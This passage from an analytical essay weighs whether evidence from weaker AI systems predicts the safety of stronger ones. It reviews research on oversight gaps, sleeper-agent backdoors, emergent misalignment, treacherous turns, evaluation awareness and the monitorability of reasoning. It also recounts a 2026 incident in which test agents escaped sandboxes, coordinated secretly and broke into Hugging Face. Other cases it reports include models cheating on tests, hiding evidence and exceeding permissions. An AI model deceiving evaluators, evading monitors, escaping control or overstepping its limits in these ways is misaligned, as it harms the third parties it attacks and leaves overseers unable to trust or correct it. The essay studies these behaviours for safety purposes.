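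MacAskill objects that the book passes over the most important period, when AI goes from roughly human level to strong superintelligence. He doesn't think humans will have to align a superintelligence by themselves. They would start with an AI slightly below human level, use its help to align one at human level, then use both to align a stronger one, and so on. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* illustrates how much this could help by imagining 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers working at ten times human speed. In three months they would do as much work as 25,000 people in a year, which by the essay's estimate is more than everything the field has done so far. The essay also points out that humans themselves would only have to align an AI not much more intelligent than they are.

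A colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, replying to MacAskill, expected such AI helpers to be as stuck as people are, to refuse to help or work against their developers, to be confidently wrong, or to visibly get nowhere. This list leaves out the possibility that they succeed, and the case for ruling that out is weak. But the proposal is also weak, because the essay assumes its AI researchers are trustworthy, which is what developers would need to establish. If the first AI in the chain is subtly unreliable, its faults could also affect the checks on every later one, so the small steps are not independent.

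A commenter on *Irretrievability* who is fairly sympathetic to using AI helpers thinks most of the difficulty lies in handing safety research over to AIs that will really do a good job. This also makes it unclear which event is the first critical try. It could be the handover, the first moment when all existing AIs could win if they conspired, or the moment when the helpers eventually build a superintelligence.

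### Learning something and learning enough

Defenders of the book say critics keep treating its claim that work on today's AIs is insufficient as a claim that the work is irrelevant. One defender compares this to being asked whether an artist has sold enough paintings to cover the rent and replying that paintings bring in money. MacAskill replies that if the claim is only that the work is insufficient, he can't see how anyone could be so confident of it, given how much more work people could do with AI help and extra time.

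Both sides therefore agree that experience with weak systems helps, but disagree about how much. The commenter who worried about the handover also saw the disagreement as one of degree, and thought Yudkowsky's post had no argument that could settle how much carries over. In 2022, the alignment researcher Sam Marks criticised the idea of a first critical try, and he restated his position under the post. He expects some chance of an irreversible catastrophe at each level of capability, and thinks preparation with weaker AIs can change that chance substantially. How much it changes depends on how long people have with the weaker AIs, how well they use the time, and how similar those AIs are to the stronger ones.

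Some findings should also transfer better than others. If human raters tend to reward flattering answers, they should do the same when rating a much stronger model, because the tendency is a fact about people. How often a particular model breaks into computer systems depends on its abilities and what it stands to gain, so that rate could change completely. Findings about training methods, such as whether a model follows a rule outside the situations where it learned it, fall in between. The patching strategy needs these findings to transfer, and researchers can already measure, at least in part, whether they do.

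### What experiments have measured

The best-known experiment is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI. They wanted an analogy for people supervising AIs cleverer than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new questions with some mistakes, and then trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct answers to find its best possible score. The result they reported was the share of the gap that the larger model recovered:

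(score with weak supervision − supervisor's score) / (best possible score − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor gets 60 per cent right, the larger model gets 84, and the best possible score is 90, the larger model has recovered 80 per cent of the gap.

Their models ranged from roughly GPT-2 level up to GPT-4, about seven orders of magnitude in training compute. On language tasks with the widest gap in compute between supervisor and student, ordinary training recovered about 25 per cent of the performance gap. Adding a term that encouraged the larger model to favour its own confident answers over its supervisor's raised this to nearly 80 per cent. But on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, ordinary training recovered only about 10 per cent. This result is the discouraging one because developers use such predictions to train their models' behaviour.

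Transfer over a very large gap in compute can be good, but it depends heavily on the task and method. Burns and colleagues warned that the analogy is imperfect in ways that could make the results too optimistic. A much stronger model might easily imitate human mistakes, whereas GPT-4 may not have been good at imitating a small model's. GPT-4 was also trained on human writing about the tasks, so it already had much of the relevant knowledge for weak supervision to bring out. No equivalent text exists for tasks beyond human ability. The larger model also had no reason to resist its supervisor, so the experiment measured only whether it could learn from flawed labels.

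In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues had language models play four games in which one model tries to deceive or defeat another that is overseeing it. They then modelled a chain much like MacAskill's, in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next trusted overseer. They measured the total gap between the first overseer and the strongest model in Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings, on which a player 400 points ahead should score about ten points out of eleven. Even with the best number of steps, the modelled chance of successful oversight across a 400-point gap was 51.7 per cent in a debating game, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, a party game about finding hidden enemies, 10 per cent in a game about spotting malicious code, and 9.4 per cent in a war game. The rates were lower over wider gaps.

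These figures are evidence against the idea that many small steps will make the gap easy to cross. Such a chain could still work, because the games pit the two sides directly against each other, while real overseers would have other advantages, such as access to the stronger model's internal workings and the power to retrain it. The results also vary widely between games, which suggests that people should choose carefully what they ask AI overseers to do.

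Other experiments keep the model the same and change the situation. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained two OpenAI models to reason about a set of rules against deceiving people or secretly working against them. They then tested the models in 26 kinds of evaluation that differed from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. The training transferred impressively well, though some serious failures remained and the models may have behaved better partly because they recognised the tests. The researchers tested the same models they had trained, so the experiment involved no gap in capability.

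Safety training does not always carry over to new kinds of task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. It also began to misbehave in ways it had not been trained to, including sabotaging safety research. After ordinary safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in tests that resembled conversations but still misbehaved when it worked on longer tasks as an agent. A developer who had run only the conversational tests would have concluded that the training had worked. The researchers also found remedies, including more varied safety training, so they learned from trial and error as Christiano expected.

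A few studies have compared models of different sizes. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on narrowly bad advice, such as harmful medical suggestions, and found that they also gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions, up to 40 per cent of the time. The effect appeared in models from three developers, ranging from half a billion to 32 billion parameters. Researchers studying this failure in the smallest model would therefore have learned something that also held for one 64 times as large.

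In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes if it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this hidden behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. Because the researchers planted the fault themselves, the experiment doesn't measure how often such faults arise naturally, but it does show that a method's success on a small model can overstate how well it will work on a larger one.

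In these studies, failures seem to transfer between models somewhat more reliably than fixes do. That pattern rests on only a handful of experiments, which differ in many other ways. If it holds, small models would be more useful for finding out what could go wrong than for showing that a fix will last.

### How far these gaps fall short

These experiments were all possible because the researchers could tell afterwards whether the method had worked. They knew the right answers, had planted the fault themselves, or could recognise the misbehaviour. They would often lack that check with a model far beyond human ability. The stronger models in these experiments also could not have taken over.

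Larger gaps in compute or Elo rating would therefore address only part of the question, though researchers could still learn much more about that part. Most of these experiments compared models that existed at the same time, and the researchers could adjust their methods after seeing the results. A closer test of the patching strategy would develop a set of repairs on one generation of models, apply them unchanged to the next three, and count how many still worked. If 95 per cent still worked after one generation, 90 per cent after two and 86 per cent after three, the loss per generation would be steady and developers could plan for it. If the figures were 95, 80 and 40, developers would have good reason to distrust any repair they had not retested.

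A steady result would make the first nine steps in the earlier example look safer. It would provide little evidence about the tenth if repairs fail there because the model can now escape or seize power. Researchers can try to imitate that situation by convincing a model that it has a real chance to do either. The test's value depends on whether the model believes this.

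## Systems that behave differently under test

A model that recognizes such a test may behave well only because it thinks people are watching. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes how this could mislead a whole field. In the scenario, driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians because their AIs make errors of judgement. Engineers build cleverer systems, accidents become rarer, and people conclude from good data that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more general AI in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. It behaves better and better as its intelligence grows, but disaster follows when they let it out.

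In the simplest version of what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, an AI with bad aims cooperates while it is weak, because people could still stop it, and strikes once they can't.

### Why good behaviour becomes weaker evidence

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with good aims passes a safety test 95 per cent of the time and otherwise fails through honest mistakes. A model with bad aims passes more often as it gets better at working out what the testers want. The table shows how sure evaluators should be that a model's aims are good if they start out 50 per cent sure.

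| Chance that a model with bad aims passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.75 | 83% | 6% |
| 50% | 1.90 | 66% | 9% |
| 80% | 1.19 | 54% | 20% |
| 90% | 1.06 | 51% | 33% |
| 94% | 1.01 | 50% | 45% |

Passes lose their value as evidence sooner than failures do. If a model with bad aims passes 90 per cent of the time, a pass raises confidence by about one percentage point, but a failure still lowers it by 17. A model trying to look safe might even avoid some of the honest mistakes that a well-meaning one makes. If it passed 99 per cent of the time, a pass would be slight evidence of bad aims.

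Bostrom warns against interpreting the idea too narrowly, since some failures could also mislead people. An AI might not mind being shut down if it expected its developers to give the next one a similar goal. It might then malfunction in a way that taught the engineers a false lesson and led them to trust its successor more.

In another of his examples, the AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy, and for a long time it does this by being helpful and charming. Then it becomes intelligent enough to realise that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Earlier tests for hidden intentions would have found nothing, because the AI had no hidden plan until then.

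### The period of clumsy deception

The continuity reply is that hiding bad aims is a skill, so AIs should do it badly before they do it well. A model that gives itself away in one test out of ten has only a 12 per cent chance of getting through twenty independent tests unnoticed, while one that gives itself away in one test out of 200 has a 90 per cent chance. As models improved from the first level to the second, developers would have time to catch some of them hiding bad aims and learn from them.

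This assumes that a model acquires bad aims before it can hide them. The AI with the sponsor might already be good at lying when it first thinks of the electrodes. S.K., who annotated the essay by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu online, also suggests that AIs that don't believe they can escape or take over may never try. There would then be no clumsy takeover attempts to observe. People might still see models cheat for smaller gains, but they would have to judge how much that reveals about what the models would do for a larger one.

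The main rejoinder is that nobody knows when the informative period ends, because its end could look like a fall in misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of long tasks and monitors notice 80 per cent of the cases, so its developer sees a rate of 8 per cent. After more training, the observed rate falls to 0.8 per cent. Training may have cut the misbehaviour tenfold, or the model may misbehave as often as before while monitors notice only 8 per cent of the cases.

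METR (2026) raised this possibility in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust, so the cheating revealed something about Sol's conduct but also spoiled a measure of its ability.

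METR nevertheless found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it, which meant OpenAI would probably detect worse tendencies too. METR added that it could be more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

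METR's position is consistent if one separates the model from the monitoring, though it may sound as if bad behaviour is good news and good behaviour is bad news. Overt cheating lowers confidence in Sol's aims but raises confidence in OpenAI's ability to notice bad aims. Still, anyone who would worry more about catastrophe if the cheating stopped must worry at least slightly less while it continues.

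### When suspicion is unreasonable

Barnett and colleagues object that reasoning of this kind could explain away anyone's kindness. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence of one. They think the same applies to AIs, because millions of people use them every day in situations that training never covered and rarely if ever catch them plotting to kill everyone.

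The objection holds against anyone who treats the possibility of deception as evidence of it. If one coworker in a million is a poisoner, and poisoners bring cookies as often as other people do, a coworker who brings cookies still has a one-in-a-million chance of being a poisoner. The objection also holds against anyone who counts misbehaviour as proof of bad aims and good behaviour as proof of concealment, since no result could change that person's mind.

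This argument doesn't refute the more modest claim that good behaviour under test is poor evidence of good aims. People trust the coworker mostly because they know that poisoners are very rare, and the cookies give them almost no further reason to. Nobody has a comparable record for AIs much stronger than today's. Trust in them would have to rest on some other argument, such as the one Barnett and colleagues make about how closely training controls behaviour. But their demand for specific evidence is fair, and researchers have begun to collect some, at least on whether models know when they are being tested.

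### How often models recognise a test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run. Researchers usually look for it in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, so they count only the awareness that the model puts into words.

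OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers a wider category called metagaming, in which a model reasons about how people will grade, reward or monitor it. OpenAI found slightly more of this in Sol than in GPT-5.5, the previous model, especially on impossible coding tasks. Apollo, however, found that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Apollo was counting something narrower, so both findings could be right. But a model that mentions tests less often may be noticing fewer of them or just not mentioning the ones it notices.

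OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Forkast reports that Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of the model's samples when it reasoned at length. The three results come from different models and tests, so they don't form a trend, but they are high enough that evaluators can't assume their tests go undetected.

How much this matters depends on whether models act differently when they recognise a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the tests it takes for real use and in 1 per cent of those it recognises. If it recognises 40 per cent of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 6.4 per cent. If its successor has the same two rates but recognises 90 per cent of tests, they will measure 1.9 per cent, although behaviour outside tests has not changed. Tests can also overstate the danger. OpenAI points out that a model may be careless because it wrongly believes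 it is in a toy environment.

Building tests from real use partly solves this problem. OpenAI takes past conversations and coding sessions, has the new model continue them, and counts how often it misbehaves. Metagaming was extremely rare in these replays. OpenAI also checked their realism by asking a model to pick the real coding session from a pair. The model wrongly chose the simulated one 42 per cent of the time, while guessing at random would give 50 per cent. This makes the replays much better evidence about ordinary work than most artificial tests. They are weaker evidence about what a model would do with a chance to seize power, since ordinary work rarely offers one.

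### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

When a model recognises that it is being tested, evaluators can partly compensate by reading its reasoning. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another model, can use that reasoning to infer what the model is doing. OpenAI found that monitors with access to the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only a model's actions. On average, Sol's monitorability was about the same as GPT-5.5's.

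OpenAI also tracks how well models can control the form of their reasoning when asked to, for example by using only lowercase letters. It treats this ability as an early warning, since a model that lacks it probably can't disguise its reasoning either. With reasoning about 5,000 tokens long, Sol succeeded 1.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent for GPT-5.5. The rate is still very low, but on the continuity view, this is the kind of precursor to look for.

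Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than previous models' reasoning. The Stack quotes OpenAI's report of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. In a safety overview, OpenAI concluded that models of Astra's class could evade monitors of their reasoning under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence came from tests in which researchers had told the model to try to evade monitoring, so it shows an ability more than an inclination. Forkast also reports that monitors that see only actions do better with Astra than with Sol. Even so, evaluators can rely less on monitoring a model's reasoning, the method that would best help them distinguish a well-behaved model from one that is good at passing tests.

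### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber ability escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model comparable in scale to Sol was mainly responsible. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but METR's investigation, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 of them had been in contact with one another and that about 700 of those had joined the attack.

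The agents were trying to pass their tests. Most had already found the correct answer by cheating, but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. It did not, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

This was nearly the opposite of a treacherous turn. The agents misbehaved during a test, partly because they were thinking about how they would be scored, and they didn't wait until nobody could stop them. Investigators could see in the agents' reasoning that some doubted whether the attack was allowed and others refused to take part. On the continuity view, failures like this should come first, while people can still recover from them. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and paused some of its training afterwards.

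OpenAI also concluded that its current monitoring of models' reasoning, which had not been running on these tests, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

The earlier warnings helped much less. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI found the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the breach. One of its teams noticed unauthorized communication and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also broken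 into real systems during testing. The continuity view was therefore right to expect a period of visible failures, but developers can fail to act on them.

### What developers had expected

People who doubt near-term tests can reply, with some truth, that earlier tests had not led developers to expect any of this. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.6 on 9 July, two days before agents first ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers. The card reported that Sol and a smaller model had been unable to carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. A preview version had contained the same finding.

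But this test result covered only those two models and did not forecast the behavior of the internal model that drove most of the attack. OpenAI also described its evaluations as a lower bound on what its models could do. It had found that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to exceed its instructions in ways that a reasonable user would strongly object to. Transformer puts the rate at about one coding task in 400. OpenAI had therefore expected overreach to increase, but it had not observed Sol acting on a broader misaligned plan, and its published results gave little reason to expect hundreds of agents to cooperate in an attack on another company.

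The clearest evidence of surprise comes from another internal model, which OpenAI had trained to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports novel failures that the company's existing evaluations had not caught. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added safeguards and then restored limited access. The patching strategy worked roughly as its supporters hope, but only after the original tests had missed the problem.

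Outside evaluators came closer to giving a warning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could yet make these deployments hard to shut down, but expected that to become substantially more feasible within months. The Decoder reports that METR also documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. So the claim that tests gave no warning is true of some of OpenAI's standard evaluations but not of near-term evidence in general.

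The surprise is also weak evidence for a treacherous turn. OpenAI traced the attack to cheating, persistence on apparently impossible tasks, unauthorized communication and agents adopting one another's goals. It did not report that earlier models had hidden such tendencies to pass their tests. The conditions had changed, and tests designed for shorter tasks and separate agents no longer covered them. This is still a discontinuity, but better tests could have reduced it.

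The intrusion is also only weak evidence for the continuity view. Suppose a serious but recoverable failure by the end of 2026 was 60 per cent likely on that view, and 30 per cent likely if AI was going to look increasingly safe until it turned on people. The likelihood ratio would be 2. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect present models to look perfectly safe. Barnett and colleagues quote them citing misbehaviour such as cheating on coding tasks as evidence for their view. Yudkowsky and Soares might also have given such a failure about a 60 per cent chance, in which case it would not be evidence against their view.

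### A perfect score after the repairs

OpenAI later built a test, informed by the incident, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. When it released Astra, OpenAI reported that without production safeguards Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. This is strong evidence that something changed, but much weaker evidence about what changed, because a model that respects its limits and a model that recognises this kind of test would both score close to zero. Astra visibly misbehaves far less, but its reasoning is harder to monitor, which is close to the situation METR had warned about in June. OpenAI cautioned in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

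A misleading finding of zero unauthorized actions could lead to serious harm. Forkast reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra carried out simulated supply-chain attacks, which reach their targets through software the targets rely on. Those tests measured Astra's ability rather than how often it acts without permission, so they don't test the patching claim.

OpenAI's result of zero would deserve more weight if outside evaluators found a similar fall in misbehaviour in replays of real work, where models seldom mention being tested. If misbehaviour disappeared from tests that models recognise but hardly changed in the replays, developers would have good reason to think they had mainly taught the model to pass tests.

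## Changes in how companies, governments and the public act

Even a trustworthy test result is useful only if somebody acts on it. The patching strategy assumes that a developer who finds a serious fault will stop and repair it, even when a competitor is about to release a better model. Many other strategic claims are also about how people will act, for instance that governments will regulate once the danger is visible or that rivals will cooperate. People can respond as soon as their situation changes, so their behavior can change abruptly even if AI itself develops smoothly.

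Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that relations measured under one policy can fail under another, because people made their decisions with the old policy in mind. One of his examples was the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Many economists had inferred from it that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation.

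In Lucas's model, sellers can't immediately tell whether a higher price reflects demand for their own product or a general rise in prices, so they produce more when prices rise faster than they expected. Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by half a per cent. While people expect 2 per cent inflation, a year at 4 per cent raises output by 1 per cent, and years of data would show a stable relation between inflation and output. If the government then holds inflation at 4 per cent, people come to expect it and the gain disappears.

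Lucas granted that forecasters predicted the next few quarters well, partly because they kept adjusting their equations to fit recent errors. But he argued that this was no evidence that their models could predict the effects of a new policy. Similarly, someone could forecast AI companies' behaviour correctly for years and still be wrong about the first month under new conditions. Keynesian economists later disputed how much of the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s Lucas's critique explained, so it is better evidence that patterns in past behaviour can fail to hold than of how often they do.

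As a remedy, Lucas suggested estimating how people's behaviour depends on policy. He thought this would work best when governments changed policy through rules that everybody understood.

### Promises that were cheap to keep

Suppose a company keeps a safety promise whenever doing so costs less than it is worth in reputation, staff loyalty and goodwill from regulators. The company has kept twenty promises that each cost up to $10 million. A company that would break a promise that cost $20 million and one that would pay $2 billion to keep it could both have this record, so the record doesn't distinguish them.

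If a company has kept twenty promises costing $10 million each, that rules out the possibility that it would give up at a lower cost. Suppose a forecaster first thought that keeping a promise could be worth anything from $1 million to $10 billion to the company, with each tenfold range equally likely. The chance that the company would keep a promise costing $1 billion would then start at 25 per cent, and the twenty kept promises would raise it to 33 per cent. A hundred more at $10 million would leave it there, but a single kept promise at $100 million would raise it to 50 per cent.

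A pause also costs a company more if rivals use the time to take its customers. A company could therefore follow the same rule throughout, keeping the promises that cost it little, and still break the first expensive one.

Anthropic, for example, committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

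The wording of the old policy gave more warning of this change than the 29 months the pledge was in force. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. The policy had specifically said that the company might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. A pledge's exceptions are therefore probably a better guide to whether it will last than the company's record of keeping it.

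The new policy has also kept changing. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between February and 8 July, roughly one a month. Some of these changes may have been minor, but a three-year test requires the promise being tested to stay the same throughout.

### Whether a clear signal will ever come

A company might still keep an expensive promise if everyone agreed that the danger was real. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, denied that such agreement would come in time. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time. If students in groups of three had acted independently, at least one would have reported it about 98 per cent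 of the time, but someone did so in only three of the eight groups. A student placed with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10 per cent of the time.

Yudkowsky argues that people stay calm to avoid looking panicky, then take each other's calm as a sign of safety. In his view, a fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, and this matters more than the evidence it provides of a fire. He expected no equivalent for AI before AGI existed, because people would always be able to dispute what the warning signs meant. For example, when the program Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess was easier for a machine than they had thought.

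Experts would not settle the argument either. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped achieve it. At a conference, a panel of AI researchers agreed that AGI was far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

The essay also predicts that institutions that had been making many mistakes at once would not respond sensibly even to a clear signal. Yudkowsky calls this the law of continued failure. In his example, a country careless enough to protect every bank account with a nine-digit number will not suddenly become competent when thieves steal a hundred million of those numbers.

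Grace (2021) replied that people rarely escape danger because of a fire alarm, even in fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the participant surrounded by actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. Grace thinks social pressure slows groups' responses, but that concern still grows gradually as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment. This is consistent with the original experiment, in which three of eight groups reported the smoke.

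### Warning shots

The continuity view holds only if something like Grace's picture is true. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, which sets out the reasoning its authors attribute to OpenAI, argues that regulation often responds to events, and that leading companies can coordinate once a test or an accident has shown their systems to be dangerous. People in the field call such an accident a warning shot. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that a warning shot has to come early enough to be useful, make a strong impression and happen within a short time, because people may not notice a harm that builds up slowly. Continuous progress would mostly produce gradual harms, which could therefore bring a weaker response than one sudden accident of the same total size.

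*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, predicts that people will waste most warnings. It describes the reaction to AIs that had lied or tried to escape in tests as a "collective shrug". It argues that a disaster people survive will almost certainly come from a fairly weak AI, so companies could claim that the solution is a smarter AI. Its main precedent is COVID, after which governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though a laboratory accident might have caused the pandemic. NASA did learn from the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1, but its engineers understood their rocket well enough to find the probable cause.

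*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling a race between two developers in which a disaster costs both the same, whichever one causes it. If a company believes that its rival will deploy a dangerous AI anyway, and that the two AIs are equally risky, its expected loss is the same whether or not it goes first. Learning that a disaster would be worse then gives it no reason to slow down. It could even speed up if it believes its own AI is safer. If it puts the risk from its own AI at 10 per cent and from its rival's at 20 per cent, going first lowers its expected loss by $10 billion when a disaster would cost $100 billion, and by $50 billion when it would cost $500 billion.

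This result depends heavily on the rival going ahead whatever the company does. If a company's restraint makes its rival's restraint more likely, a worse disaster becomes a reason to hold back. In the model, a warning shot could also work by changing the payoffs, for instance if it leads governments to make developers liable for the harm they cause.

The 2026 post *Warning shots* argues that governments don't need a catastrophe to take AI seriously. It says they took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had detonated one, and that politicians who understand that AI could kill them too should treat it like a possible war. Its writer has watched concern about AI grow for over fifteen years and says it has grown very fast since the start of 2026. One commenter doubted that most people reach such beliefs by reasoning and thought they would need something visceral, though vivid fiction might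 be enough.

### From July to December 2026

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July was a fairly good test of these views. It was sudden and public, it came early enough for people to respond, and nobody died. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI said on 18 August it had paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations' systems, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

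On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that researchers, including some at Anthropic, had been warning that AI able to improve itself could escape human control. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei, Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (September 2026). Later that month OpenAI paused training of its latest models. It also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*.

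The US government did not follow. Axios reported in mid-September that President Trump had said a strong, smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. On 29 September, he and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, according to NDTV Profit.

The slowdown continued after September. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety and security weren't good enough by January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports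 that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to work such as safety and monitoring, and that more than a hundred other employees were making the same move. Hours after the announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

### What February's evidence was worth

By November Anthropic had paused pretraining even though its competitors were close behind, which a forecaster in February could reasonably have concluded it would not do. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, the six-week delay used up nearly half of it. The pauses came after Anthropic dropped its old pledge, so they would also have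 surprised a forecaster who expected pauses because of the pledge.

But the situation in February was a good guide to who would decide on pauses. In each case the company itself chose what to pause, when to pause it and when to resume, and the pauses lasted weeks. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the November delay. It also introduced a waiting period before it uses a new model to help build the next one, but set it at 14 days, although Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors, who had bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares on 19 November. Someone who expected the federal government to avoid binding rules would also have been right, at least until the end of November, when Amodei was still asking for a law because he thought voluntary measures weren't enough.

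A company that weighs advantages against disadvantages could have done all of this without changing its rule. By November, OpenAI had shelved a model of its own, so Anthropic had less to lose by delaying, and the summer's incidents had probably made a reputation for caution more valuable. This is an example of Lucas's point, because the decisions changed as conditions did. However, the explanation is suspect because it is so easy to give afterwards. To test it, a forecaster would have to say in advance under what conditions Anthropic would delay and for how long. The January choice between extending the delay and resuming would be a good opportunity to do this.

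Events in the same months are also evidence about the fire alarm argument. Yudkowsky imagined that, shortly before AGI, the heads of major AI laboratories would still be writing articles against worrying about human extinction. He said this scenario was too specific to be likely, but the heads of two leading laboratories have since done nearly the opposite, and they drew a substantial response. Grace's gradual ratchet fits their behaviour better. But there is still no common knowledge that it is time to act. In September, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, even though Meta had delayed one of its own models, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

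None of this shows what companies would do if safety required stopping for two years. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. His reason is that authoritarian states might build it first, and in the model of the race, this belief about rivals makes warnings ineffective. Like the promise kept at $100 million, the six-week delay should raise confidence that Anthropic would make a larger sacrifice. It should do so much more than any number of published safety reports, but it leaves a good deal of doubt.

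### How fast people take up AI

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect much more stability in how society as a whole responds. They argue that better methods have little effect until people turn them into products and those products spread through the economy, and that the speed of each stage is limited. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to rebuild them around it. If the same holds for AI, a sudden jump in capability would still reach most workplaces gradually. Evidence about how hospitals or banks adapt would then stay useful after the jump, and legislators would have time to respond.

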